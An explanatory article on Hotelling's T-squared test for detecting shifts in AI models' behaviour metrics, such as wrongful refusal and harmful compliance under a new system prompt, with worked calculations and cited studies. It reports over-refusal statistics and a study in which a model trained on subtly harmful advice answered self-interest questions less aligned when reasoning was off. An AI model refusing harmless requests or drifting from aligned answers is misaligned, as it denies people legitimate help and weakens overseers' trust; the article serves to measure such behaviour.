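# Hotelling's T-squared test for changes in an AI model's behaviour across deployment conditions

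## Comparing a model's behaviour on several metrics at once

Hotelling's T-squared test compares two sets of observations when each observation contains several numbers. It extends the t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, to lists of averages. The test is useful for evaluating AI language models because evaluators usually score a model on many kinds of behaviour together, and the scores can change with conditions such as the language of the conversation or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation). Hardly anyone has published results from the test on language models' safety scores, so most claims about how it would perform there rest on statistical theory and worked calculation.

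### One change, two kinds of failure

Suppose a company wants to give its assistant a new system prompt that asks for more caution. It sends the assistant the same 100 test requests twice, first without the new system prompt and then with it. Fifty of the requests are harmless but sound alarming, and the other 50 are harmful. A grader scores every response 1 or 0 on each of two failures: wrongful refusal, where the assistant turns down a harmless request, and harmful compliance, where it helps with a harmful one.

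| Failure | Without the new prompt | With it | Prompts where the failure stopped | Prompts where it started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 6 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Harmful compliance | 20 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

These counts are invented, but real ones are similar. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe counterparts. They tested it without a system prompt and with one they had written to elicit supportive refusals. With the system prompt, the refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. On unsafe prompts it rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, so harmful compliance fell from 41.0% to 21.5%.

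A *condition* is one fixed setting in which a model runs. The example has two conditions, one with the new system prompt and one without it, and everything else must stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave a model extra training on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than that version. An evaluator who changed the system prompt and the reasoning setting together could not tell which change had affected the scores.

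A *metric* is a number given to each response for one kind of behaviour. A *shift* is a true difference between two conditions in the average of one or more metrics. The measured difference only estimates the shift, because another 100 prompts would give slightly different counts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population. On that view, the shift is the difference over the whole population.

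Adding the failures up and testing only the total can hide changes in opposite directions. In the example, the total goes from 26 to 25 even though the two failures change by 7 and 8 points. This also happens with real models. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear movement on two dimensions of behaviour while the overall score across all seven did not change. Testing only one of the metrics is not enough either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 open models and found almost no relation between them. One model, Airavata-7B, refused 40.70% of benign prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. *EmoRSS* (2026), which presents a method for reducing refusals triggered by emotional wording, reports both rates for this reason. In one of its two models, harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08% while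 benign refusals fell.

### Averages, spread and the covariance matrix

The mean of a metric is the sum of its scores divided by the number of prompts. Without the new system prompt, the two means are 0.06 and 0.20, which together form the mean vector.

The variance measures how spread out the scores are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, with n − 1 instead of n as the divisor. For a metric made of zeros and ones, the variance is almost exactly p(1 − p), where p is the mean. This gives 0.057 for wrongful refusal and 0.162 for harmful compliance.

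The covariance measures how two metrics vary together across prompts. To calculate it, we subtract each metric's mean from its score on each prompt, multiply the two differences, and average the products over the prompts. The result is positive when the two metrics tend to be high on the same prompts and negative when a high score on one tends to go with a low score on the other. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

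In the example no response can score 1 on both metrics, because a request is either harmless or harmful. That alone pushes the covariance below zero, to −0.012, and the correlation to −0.13. The covariance matrix collects all of this in one table, with the variances on the diagonal:

| | Wrongful refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 0.057 | −0.012 |
| Harmful compliance | −0.012 | 0.162 |

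With ten metrics, the table would have ten rows and ten columns, with 45 different covariances. Each covariance describes how two metrics vary together across responses in one condition. The near-zero correlation that Al Hasan and Biswas report (r = −0.032) was calculated across models, so an evaluator cannot use it to fill in the table.

### Testing a single metric

The rise in wrongful refusals from 6 to 13 could reflect a shift in the model's behaviour or chance in which prompts were used, and many evaluators never check which. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% report any statistics.

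The company ran the same prompts under both conditions, so it has a *paired design* and can analyse differences. For each prompt it subtracts the old score from the new one. The result is +1 where the failure started, −1 where it stopped and 0 where nothing changed. In an *unpaired design* each condition has its own prompts, or the analyst has only totals and cannot match the responses. Miller sets out what the pairing buys. The standard error is the typical distance between an average from a sample of this size and the true average, and for the difference between two conditions A and B its square is

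unpaired: SE² = (s²_A + s²_B) / n

paired: SE² = (s²_A + s²_B − 2s_AB) / n

where s²_A and s²_B are the metric's variances in the two conditions and s_AB is the covariance between a prompt's score in one condition and its score in the other. Some prompts draw a refusal whatever the system prompt is, which makes s_AB positive and the paired error smaller. For wrongful refusal it falls from 0.041 to 0.033.

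The *t statistic* divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average of the differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of prompts. The t statistic is 0.07 / 0.0326 = 2.15 for wrongful refusal and −0.08 / 0.0367 = −2.18 for harmful compliance. Without the pairing, the t statistic for wrongful refusal would be only 1.69.

The *p-value* turns this into a probability:

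p = P(|T| ≥ |t|, if there is no shift)

where T is the t statistic that a fresh sample would give. It comes to 0.034 for wrongful refusal and 0.032 for harmful compliance. Both figures are approximate, since only 11 and 14 prompts changed and the calculation leans on a bell curve. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 ways in which people misread such numbers. The commonest is probably to take 0.034 as a 3.4% chance that there is no shift. The p-value cannot be that, because its calculation assumes from the start that there is none. It also assumes everything else in the statistical model, so a small value may come from a broken assumption instead of a shift.

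A test reports a shift when p is at or below a cut-off α, usually 0.05, which the analyst fixes before looking at the data. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of such a report when nothing has shifted:

false-alarm rate = P(p ≤ α, if there is no shift) = α

The last equality holds only if the assumptions hold, and an evaluator can check it by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan drew two samples of answers from each of 40 model versions and tested for a difference within each pair, where the true difference is zero. The test gave 2 false alarms in 40 on self-interest questions, matching the expected 5%. It gave 1 in 40 on questions about accepting human oversight and none on harmful requests.

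*Power* is the probability that a test reports a shift of a given size δ when the shift exists. With α at 0.05 and a reasonably large sample it is roughly

power ≈ Φ(δ / SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. If the new system prompt truly raises wrongful refusal by 7 points, a test on 100 prompts has a power of about 57%, little better than a coin toss. The usual target is 80%, which requires a shift of 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points here. Small shifts need far more data. In a worked example with a similar variance, Miller arrives at 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power.

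### Ten metrics and a 40% chance of a false alarm

A safety evaluation rarely stops at two metrics. It may add flattery, leaks of private data, false statements and so on, each with its own test at 5%. If nothing has shifted and the tests are independent, each one stays silent with probability 0.95, and all ten stay silent with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

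1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.40

Hassall and Mead (2018), in *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*, give this calculation for biologists who measure many molecules at once. The false-alarm rate of a set of tests is the probability that at least one of them indicates a shift when there is none. A company that runs ten uncorrected tests after every harmless update would get at least one false alarm after about two in five of those updates.

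The simple remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of tests. With ten metrics and α = 0.05, a test is significant only if p ≤ 0.005. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, however the metrics are correlated. The correction is named after the mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although according to *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term, the method was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn.

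A Bonferroni correction should divide the significance threshold by the number of tests the analyst ran, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons. After a correction for all 36 by Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

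The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms but reduces power. With two metrics the cut-off is 0.025, and the power to detect the 7-point shift drops from about 57% to 46%. The correction is also stricter than it needs to be when metrics overlap. In the extreme case, where ten metrics are identical, ten tests at 0.005 amount to a single test at 0.005, so the false-alarm rate is a tenth of the intended rate. Arawjo warns that the correction can be too strict in AI evaluations for the same reason, because comparisons share test items and so depend strongly on each other.

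### No shift in the averages, or no change at all

The hypothesis that a test sets out to reject is its null hypothesis. Two of them are easy to confuse when someone asks whether a new system prompt "changed anything":

- No average has shifted: every metric has the same true mean in both conditions.
- Nothing about the behaviour has changed: the model's responses follow the same probability distribution in both conditions.

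If a model's behaviour is unchanged, its averages are too, but the averages can also stay the same when the behaviour changes. For example, the assistant might wrongly refuse six harmless requests in each condition, about medicines before and locks after, and the average would be 0.06 both times. The metrics can also fail to capture a change. Some responses to a distressed user acknowledge the emotion but never answer the request, and a count of explicit refusals misses them. In *EmoRSS*, annotations of 128 such exchanges showed that the paper's method raised the number of substantive answers from 98 to 112 in one model, partly by replacing these empty replies with real answers.

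Hotelling's test addresses the hypothesis about averages. Penn State's *Women's Health Survey*, a course example about diet, tests a hypothesis of the same form. Its null hypothesis is that women on average meet the guideline for every nutrient, so a departure on any one nutrient makes it false. Tests of whole distributions exist for the wider hypothesis of no change at all. Some familiar procedures don't clearly separate the two hypotheses. The paired permutation test in Chandrahas's software computes its p-value by assuming that the two sets of scores are interchangeable on every item, which is close to the wider hypothesis, yet analysts read the result as a test of the average difference.

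A high p-value means that the data would not be unusual if there were no shift. With 100 prompts, they would not be very unusual under a shift of several points either, so a high p-value establishes neither hypothesis.

The company's two p-values, 0.034 and 0.032, would each count as a shift if that metric were the only one tested. Neither is below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.025, even though both averages moved by more than two standard errors. *Separate tests*, one per metric, detect a shift only if at least one p-value falls below this stricter cut-off. A *joint test* such as Hotelling's uses the covariance matrix to combine the differences on all metrics into one number, which it compares with a single cut-off. It could therefore detect a shift when two metrics each narrowly miss the stricter cut-off, but could also miss a clear shift in one metric if the others didn't move.

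## How Hotelling's T-squared works

In 1908 William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out how the ratio of a sample's mean to its standard deviation varies by chance, which became the basis of the t-test. Harold Hotelling extended this ratio to several correlated measurements at once in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio* (1931).

### From t to T-squared

For a single metric in a paired design, the square of the t statistic is

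t² = n d̄² / s² = n · d̄ · (s²)⁻¹ · d̄

The second way of writing it carries over to several metrics. Each prompt now gives a list of differences, one per metric. The average difference d̄ becomes a vector of average differences, and the variance s² becomes S, the covariance matrix of the differences:

T² = n d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

The raised T turns the column of averages into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, the matrix that undoes multiplication by S. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays the same role as dividing by the variance. From here on, p on its own is the number of metrics.

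S is calculated from the change in scores on each prompt, so it differs from the covariance matrix of the scores within a single condition. In the company's comparison of its assistant with and without the new system prompt, the variance is 0.106 for the changes in wrongful refusal and 0.135 for the changes in harmful compliance. The correlation r between the two changes is only 0.05.

With two metrics, the matrix formula reduces to one that needs only the two t statistics and r:

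T² = (t₁² + t₂² − 2 r t₁ t₂) / (1 − r²)

The company's t statistics were 2.15 and −2.18, which gives a T² of 9.8. With two metrics and 100 prompts, a T² above 6.24 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.01, so the joint test detects a change that both separate tests missed after the Bonferroni correction.

For an unpaired design with n₁ responses in condition A and n₂ in condition B, Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the statistic as

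T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (x̄_A − x̄_B)ᵀ S_pool⁻¹ (x̄_A − x̄_B)

S_pool = ((n₁ − 1) S_A + (n₂ − 1) S_B) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here x̄_A and x̄_B are the mean vectors, and S_A and S_B are the covariance matrices of the scores within each condition. Pooling S_A and S_B assumes that the two conditions have the same true covariance matrix. Another version of the test avoids this assumption by using S_A/n₁ + S_B/n₂. The two versions give the same T² when n₁ = n₂.

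If the company had sent 100 requests in one condition and 100 different ones in the other, and had found the same failure counts, T² would be 4.6 and the p-value 0.10. Pairing matters as much for the joint test as for a single t-test.

### What the inverse covariance matrix does

When the metrics are uncorrelated, S⁻¹ divides each squared difference by its variance, and T² is the sum of the squared t statistics. When they are correlated, some combinations of changes are more likely than others to arise by chance, and S⁻¹ gives those combinations less weight. The square root of d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction.

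Each possible result can be plotted as a point, with the t statistic of one metric on the horizontal axis and that of the other on the vertical axis. Two separate tests at the 5% level are both non-significant inside a square around zero, where each t statistic lies between −1.98 and 1.98. The joint test is non-significant inside an ellipse. If the changes have a correlation of 0.6, the ellipse is long and thin and tilts to the upper right. It extends to (2.23, 2.23), beyond the corner of the square, but along the other diagonal it extends only to (1.12, −1.12), well inside the square.

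A result can therefore fall outside the box and inside the ellipse. The lecture notes *Inference based on the MVN* (multivariate normal distribution) give an example using real exam marks from 203 students. The average marks were 62.1 in probability and 62.7 in statistics, against a target of 60 in each. Separate t-tests reject the target in both subjects, with p-values of 0.032 and 0.031, but the joint test does not reject it, with a p-value of 0.061. Marks in the two subjects had a correlation of about 0.64, so a sample of students who happened to be good at one would probably be good at the other too, and the second high average adds little evidence to the first.

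Two details in the same notes make it easy to get the arithmetic wrong. S is calculated with a divisor of n instead of n − 1, so the multiplier in front has to be n − 1 instead of n. The R software also prints "T.2 = 2.8444" for the exam marks, which is T² converted to another scale; the unconverted value is 5.72.

### Two small changes in opposite directions

The test is attractive for evaluating a model because of the opposite disagreement, where a point falls inside the box but outside the ellipse. The numbers in this example are invented.

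The company grades the same 100 requests under both conditions on two scales from 0 to 10. *Hedging* is how heavily the reply is loaded with warnings, and *vagueness* is how much practical detail it leaves out. With the new system prompt, average hedging rises by 0.36 and average vagueness falls by 0.36. The per-request differences have a standard deviation of 2 on each scale, so both standard errors are 2/√100 = 0.2 and the t statistics are 1.8 and −1.8. Each p-value is about 0.075, so neither shift is significant at the 5% level, even without a correction for running two tests.

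The correlation between the differences is 0.6, so when the new system prompt adds warnings to a reply, it also tends to make the reply vaguer. The covariance is 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4, which completes S. To invert S, we swap the two variances, change the sign of the covariance and divide every entry by 4 × 4 − 2.4² = 10.24.

| | Hedging | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| S, hedging row | 4 | 2.4 |
| S, vagueness row | 2.4 | 4 |
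| S⁻¹, hedging row | 0.391 | −0.234 |
| S⁻¹, vagueness row | −0.234 | 0.391 |

The rest is multiplication:

S⁻¹ d̄ = (0.225, −0.225)

d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄ = 0.36 × 0.225 + (−0.36) × (−0.225) = 0.162

T² = 100 × 0.162 = 16.2

The critical value is again 6.24, and the p-value is about 0.0006.

Two unremarkable t statistics can give such a small p-value because the errors in the two averages have the same correlation as the differences themselves. A sample that happens to contain many prompts on which replies gain warnings will probably also contain many on which they get vaguer. Suppose that nothing has shifted and chance alone has pushed average hedging up by 1.8 standard errors. We would then expect average vagueness to be up too, by about 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 standard errors, give or take √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. It is instead down by 1.8. That is 2.88 below the expected value, or 3.6 times the typical deviation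 of 0.8. T² adds the two surprises together:

1.8² + 3.6² = 3.24 + 12.96 = 16.2

If both averages had gone up by 1.8 standard errors, the second would have been only 0.9 typical deviations from its expected value. T² would have been 4.05 and the p-value 0.14. If the correlation were zero, T² would be 6.48 for either pattern, just above the critical value.

### The largest t over all weighted sums

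Hotelling's test can also be derived without any matrix inverse at the start. An evaluator could combine the metrics into one score by giving each a weight, and run an ordinary t-test on that score. If a is the vector of weights, the squared t statistic is

t²(a) = n (aᵀd̄)² / (aᵀSa)

The value of t depends on the weights. In the hedging example, equal weights add the two changes and give a t of zero, since 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. Weights of 1 and −1 give hedging minus vagueness, whose average change is 0.72. The variance of this difference is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2.4 = 3.2, so the standard error is 0.179 and t is 4.02. Squaring t gives 16.2, which equals T².

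This is no coincidence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(aᵀd̄)² ≤ (aᵀSa) · (d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄)

for any weights whatever. Dividing both sides by aᵀSa and multiplying by n shows that t²(a) can never exceed T². It equals T² when the weights are proportional to S⁻¹d̄, which in the example is (0.225, −0.225), or 1 and −1 after rescaling. T² is thus the largest squared t statistic that any weighted sum of the metrics can produce.

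The statistician S. N. Roy turned this idea into a general method for building tests, the *union-intersection principle*. No metric's average has shifted if and only if no weighted sum of the metrics has shifted on average. So we can test every weighted sum and reject the joint hypothesis if any of them gives a large enough t. The cut-off has to be stricter than for a single t-test, because searching over weights makes a large t more likely by chance. With two metrics and 100 prompts, the best weighted sum needs a t of 2.50, the square root of 6.24, instead of the usual 1.98. With ten metrics it needs about 4.6. An evaluator who fixed the weights before seeing the data could use 1.98 in both cases, but would be testing only that one sum.

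For the company's two failures, the best weights are 0.69 for wrongful refusal and −0.62 for harmful compliance. The weighted sum is close to refusals of harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, so it roughly measures how readily the assistant refuses any request. These weights are easy to interpret, but in general the weights are a poor guide to which metrics have moved.

### Why rescaling and re-mixing change nothing

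Multiplying a metric by a constant, or replacing two metrics with their sum and difference, leaves T² exactly as it was. The set of all possible weighted sums is the same before and after, so its largest t is the same too. In matrix terms, an invertible matrix A turns the average differences into Ad̄ and the covariance matrix into ASAᵀ, and A then cancels:

n (Ad̄)ᵀ (ASAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ad̄) = n d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

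Hotelling (1936) singled out this invariance under linear transformations when he described his earlier test.

Separate t-tests lack this property, so whether they detect the change depends on how the company defines its metrics. They find no significant change in hedging or vagueness. If the company had instead recorded the sum and difference of the two metrics, t-tests on the same replies would have given 0 for the sum and 4.02 for the difference, which is significant after any reasonable correction for multiple testing. T² is 16.2 for both pairs of metrics.

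Because of this invariance, a company that cares ten times as much about harmful compliance as about wrongful refusals cannot give harmful compliance more weight in the test by multiplying its score by ten. The evaluator also cannot add the total number of failures as a third metric beside its two components, because the total contains no new information and S would then have no inverse.

### The distribution of T-squared when nothing has shifted

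To turn T² into a p-value, we need to know how large it gets by chance. Suppose that the differences for each prompt are independent draws from a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. If no average has shifted and n is larger than p, then

((n − p) / (p(n − 1))) · T² ~ F(p, n − p)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". F(p, n − p) is the distribution of a ratio of two independent averages of squared standard normal variables, with p squares in the upper average and n − p in the lower one. For the hedging example, the left-hand side is (98/198) × 16.2 = 8.02, and the 5% critical value of F(2, 98) is 3.09. With exactly two metrics the p-value even has a simple formula:

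p-value = (1 + T²/(n − 1))^(−(n − 2)/2) = (1 + 16.2/99)^(−49) ≈ 0.0006

The unpaired statistic has a similar law, which Feng gives as

((n₁ + n₂ − p − 1) / (p(n₁ + n₂ − 2))) · T² ~ F(p, n₁ + n₂ − p − 1)

The proof for the paired case has four steps. Feng and the lecture notes *Hotelling's T² distribution* both set out the first three.

1. If nothing has shifted, √n d̄ has a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the true covariance matrix that S estimates.
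2. The matrix (n − 1)S follows a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is independent of d̄. The Wishart distribution plays the part for covariance matrices that the chi-squared distribution plays for a single variance.
3. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of Σ, turns √n d̄ into a vector Z of independent standard normal variables. The same operation on both sides of (n − 1)S turns it into a Wishart matrix W whose true covariance matrix is the identity. Then T² = (n − 1) ZᵀW⁻¹Z, and Σ has disappeared.
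4. The quantity (n − 1) ZᵀW⁻¹Z converts to F.

The third step makes the test usable. The true covariance matrix Σ of a model's metrics is unknown, but the distribution of T² doesn't depend on it, so the same critical value works for any Σ.

For the last step, Lauritzen (2008), in *Wilks' Λ and Hotelling's T²*, calculates the determinant of one matrix in two ways. The matrix consists of W with Z added as an extra row and column, and equating the two results gives

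1 / (1 + T²/(n − 1)) = det(W) / det(W + ZZᵀ)

The right-hand side is the ratio of the data's scatter around their own average to their scatter around zero. If the average is far from zero, the denominator is much larger than the numerator and the ratio is small. Under the null hypothesis, ZZᵀ is a Wishart matrix with one degree of freedom, and the ratio follows a Beta distribution with parameters (n − p)/2 and p/2. If B is the ratio, then (1 − B)/B = T²/(n − 1), and multiplying this by (n − p)/p gives a variable with the F distribution above.

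Lauritzen also points out that Hotelling's test is equivalent to the likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit the best normal model with no shift and the best normal model with any shift. The squared t statistic, the weighted sums and the likelihood ratio therefore all lead to the same test.

As n grows with p fixed, S converges to Σ and the distribution of T² approaches the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With 100 prompts and two metrics, the chi-squared critical value is 5.99, close to the exact value of 6.24. With 100 prompts and ten metrics, the chi-squared value is 18.3 and the exact value is 21.3, so using the chi-squared value would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%.

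The chi-squared limit doesn't require normal data, because averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. *Sharp moderate deviations and uniform Berry–Esseen bounds for Hotelling's T²-statistic* (2026) proves bounds on the remaining error for both the paired and the unpaired statistic, assuming finite moments of a certain order instead of normality. Some of the bounds apply to the far tail of the distribution, where small p-values come from. These results don't establish how well scores from language models meet the other assumptions, such as independence between prompts.

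### Noncentrality

When there is a shift, T² tends to be larger, and a single number determines by how much. The *noncentrality* of a paired comparison is

λ = n δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where δ is the vector of true shifts and Σ the true covariance matrix of the differences. It is T² with the true values in place of the estimates. For an unpaired comparison, n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) replaces n, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores within a condition.

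With normal data, the scaled T² then follows a *noncentral* F distribution, which depends only on p, n − p and the noncentrality λ. The test therefore has the same power against two shifts with the same λ, even if they look quite different. With two metrics and 100 prompts, a λ of about 10 gives 80% power.

In large samples, T² averages about p + λ, where p is the number of metrics and λ is the noncentrality. A T² of 16.2 on two metrics therefore suggests a noncentrality of about 14, because chance contributes about 2 even when nothing has shifted.

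The noncentrality, λ, is proportional to the number of prompts. Suppose the true shifts in the hedging example were 0.36 and −0.36, so that λ is 16.2 with 100 prompts. If vagueness had risen by 0.36 instead of falling, λ would be 4.05, and the company would need 400 prompts to reach 16.2.

### Three or more conditions

Multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) extends Hotelling's test to three or more conditions, such as the same model used in English, Hindi and Swahili. Its null hypothesis is that all the conditions have the same true mean vector. MANOVA compares the spread of the conditions' mean vectors around the overall mean with the spread of responses within each condition.

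Two mean vectors lie on one line, so one number can describe how far apart they are. Three can form a triangle, and there is no single best way to reduce a triangle to a number. In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, Hotelling explained that the analysis of variance has no unique multivariate version because there are many more null hypotheses and alternatives of interest in several dimensions. Statistical software usually prints four statistics: Wilks' lambda, Pillai's trace, the Hotelling–Lawley trace and Roy's largest root. With two conditions, all four are functions of T² and give the same p-value.

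Some published MANOVAs are therefore Hotelling tests. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared essays that people revised using a language model with essays they revised using a search engine, on seven dimensions of quality. The final essays did not differ significantly overall (F(7, 13) = 2.52, p = 0.071). These degrees of freedom correspond to 20 pairs, and converting F back gives a T² of 25.8, which is not significant with so many metrics and so few pairs. One dimension, accuracy, did differ significantly when tested on its own, with averages of 4.08 and 3.60.

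### Uses on AI models

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, by Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), applied Hotelling's test to the output of AI models. The researchers tested whether 162 contrastive vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, associate words with the same colours as people do. The colours came from the board game Hues and Cues, whose board has 480 coloured squares. The researchers gave each square two coordinates on a standard colour chart.

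The human answers came from 316 people, after the researchers excluded nine who reported colour blindness. Each person picked squares for 15 of 100 words, such as "banana" and "rage", and every word received at least 20 answers. For each word and model, the researchers took the five colours that the model matched most closely to the word and compared them with the human answers, using an unpaired T² test on the two coordinates. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as a failure. They also used the Mahalanobis distance to check whether the model's best colour was an outlier among the human answers.

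The two checks gave very different results. For plants, the best colour from the SigLIP family of models was an outlier only 3% of the time, while an individual person's choice was an outlier 13% of the time when compared with everyone else's. On the T² test, average failure rates for families of models were often between 40% and 70%. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that the models find the typical colour of a word but miss the secondary associations that people have.

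The T² results don't support that conclusion well. Hotelling's test compares only the centres of the two sets of colours, so it cannot show whether a model reproduces the variety of human answers around the centre. Much of the gap between the two checks is also expected from the arithmetic. For a word with 40 human answers and five model colours, if the pooled covariance matrix is close to the human one, the T² test counts a failure once the two centres are about 1.2 Mahalanobis units apart, while a single colour has to be about 2.4 units from the human centre to count as an outlier. The p-values also do not have their usual meaning, because the five colours are the top of a ranking and not a random sample.

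Unlike that study, which compared models with people, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model under two conditions. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to choose between options with unknown rewards using a record of earlier choices and results. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would not be affected by reordering the record, or by any other rearrangement that keeps the relevant information. The researchers ran each model on an original record and a rearranged one, took the difference in the probability of each action, and applied the paired T² test, with the null hypothesis that every average difference is zero. The test consistently rejected this hypothesis, even where the models' decisions were about as good as those of a standard Bayesian method.

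The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so their differences add up to zero and S has no inverse unless the analyst leaves one action out. Because T² is invariant, its value is the same whichever action is left out. Chen and colleagues warn that the original and rearranged records must follow different distributions. If the original records are already in random order and the researcher shuffles them again, the average difference is zero by symmetry, however strongly order affects the model's choices in each individual case.

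*Large Language Models Meet User Interfaces* (2024) also used MANOVA to compare two versions of a teaching assistant built on a language model. It compared four qualities of their feedback, including empathy and level of detail. The study treats the assumptions of normal data and equal covariance matrices as satisfied, but it reports p-values of 0 from its checks, which are strong evidence against both assumptions.

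None of these studies measured safety, and no published study seems to apply T² or MANOVA to a language model's safety metrics. Evaluators with several such metrics test them separately or reduce them to one score. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compared the average of a single safety score between pairs of topics, such as misinformation and self-harm, correcting for the number of pairs.

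*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) had data much closer to what a joint test needs. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller model draft text for it to check. The main experiment ran the same prompts with and without speculative decoding on four safety tasks and two tests of general ability, giving 16,783 paired samples. The study used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where a yes-or-no outcome changed, and equivalence tests with a margin of 3 percentage points. A follow-up experiment corrected for 11 tests on one benchmark, which lowered the cut-off for significance to 0.0045. In the strictest setting, 267 of 2,859 outputs differed from those of the model running alone, and only 10 of those differences changed whether a response counted as safe.

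## When the joint test detects more than separate tests, and when less

The joint test uses the correlations between metrics, which separate tests ignore, but a correlation can reduce its power as easily as increase it. Part of the joint test's advantage over separate tests does not depend on correlation.

The joint test detected a change in both worked examples so far, but for different reasons. In the company's comparison of wrongful refusals and harmful compliance, T² was 9.8 and the two squared t statistics add up to 9.4, so the correlation contributed almost nothing. The test reached significance by combining two moderate shifts. In the hedging and vagueness example, the squared t statistics add up to only 6.5, and the correlation raised T² to 16.2.

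Many safety evaluations probably resemble the first example. If each behaviour has its own set of prompts, the errors in the averages are nearly independent, so the joint test has little correlation to use.

### What a correlation does to two metrics

The power of the joint test depends on its noncentrality λ. For two metrics in a paired design, Perlman (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test*, writes it as

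λ = n γ₁² · (1 − 2ηρ + η²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here γ₁ is the standardised shift of the first metric, meaning its shift divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The ratio η is the second metric's standardised shift divided by the first's, and ρ is the true correlation between the differences. The factor nγ₁² is the noncentrality of a test on the first metric alone, so the fraction gives the gain from including the second one. Some values of the fraction are:

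| Shift in the second metric | ρ = −0.6 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, same direction (η = 1) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 times the first (η = 0.6) | 3.25 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| None (η = 0) | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 5.26 |
| Equal, opposite direction (η = −1) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

The pattern is easier to see if we rewrite the fraction as

1 + (η − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)

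When the first metric shifts by one standardised unit, the predicted shift in the second, given their correlation, is ρ units. The second metric adds to λ only insofar as its shift differs from that prediction. With a correlation of 0.6, a second metric that shifts 0.6 times as much as the first adds nothing to λ.

A second metric that has not shifted can still help detect a shift in the first, as the third row shows. The two metrics share some random variation, so the test can use the second to subtract part of the noise in the first. With a correlation of 0.9, adding the unshifted metric makes λ more than five times as large.

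The sign of the correlation depends on how the metrics are scored. If the company scored "answered in full" instead of "vague", the correlation and the shift in that metric would both change sign, and λ would stay the same. The correlation's effect on λ depends on whether the shifts follow the usual relationship between the metrics or go against it. When both shifts have the same sign, a positive correlation lowers λ unless it exceeds 2η/(1 + η²). For η = 0.5 that limit is 0.8, so most positive correlations found in practice would reduce the power.

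A teaching program from UCLA uses simulated data to show how the correlation between two variables affects the joint test. The averages of both variables differ between two groups in the same direction, and the joint test initially just misses significance. Setting the correlation to 0.6 barely changes the two t statistics but moves the joint test well away from significance. Setting it to −0.6 makes the joint test significant.

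A system prompt that makes an assistant more cautious may well raise both hedging and vagueness on the same prompts. The shift would then follow the correlation between the two metrics, and the joint test would gain little from the second metric. A system prompt that asks for both warnings and practical detail would shift the metrics against their correlation, and the joint test would detect that shift very well. These examples are reasoned from the formula, and finding out which case is more common would require measured correlations between changes in safety metrics.

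### Rao's paradox

Sometimes every separate test rejects its own hypothesis, but the joint test doesn't reject the hypothesis that nothing has shifted. Statisticians call this *Rao's paradox*, after C. R. Rao. The exam marks in the previous section are an example.

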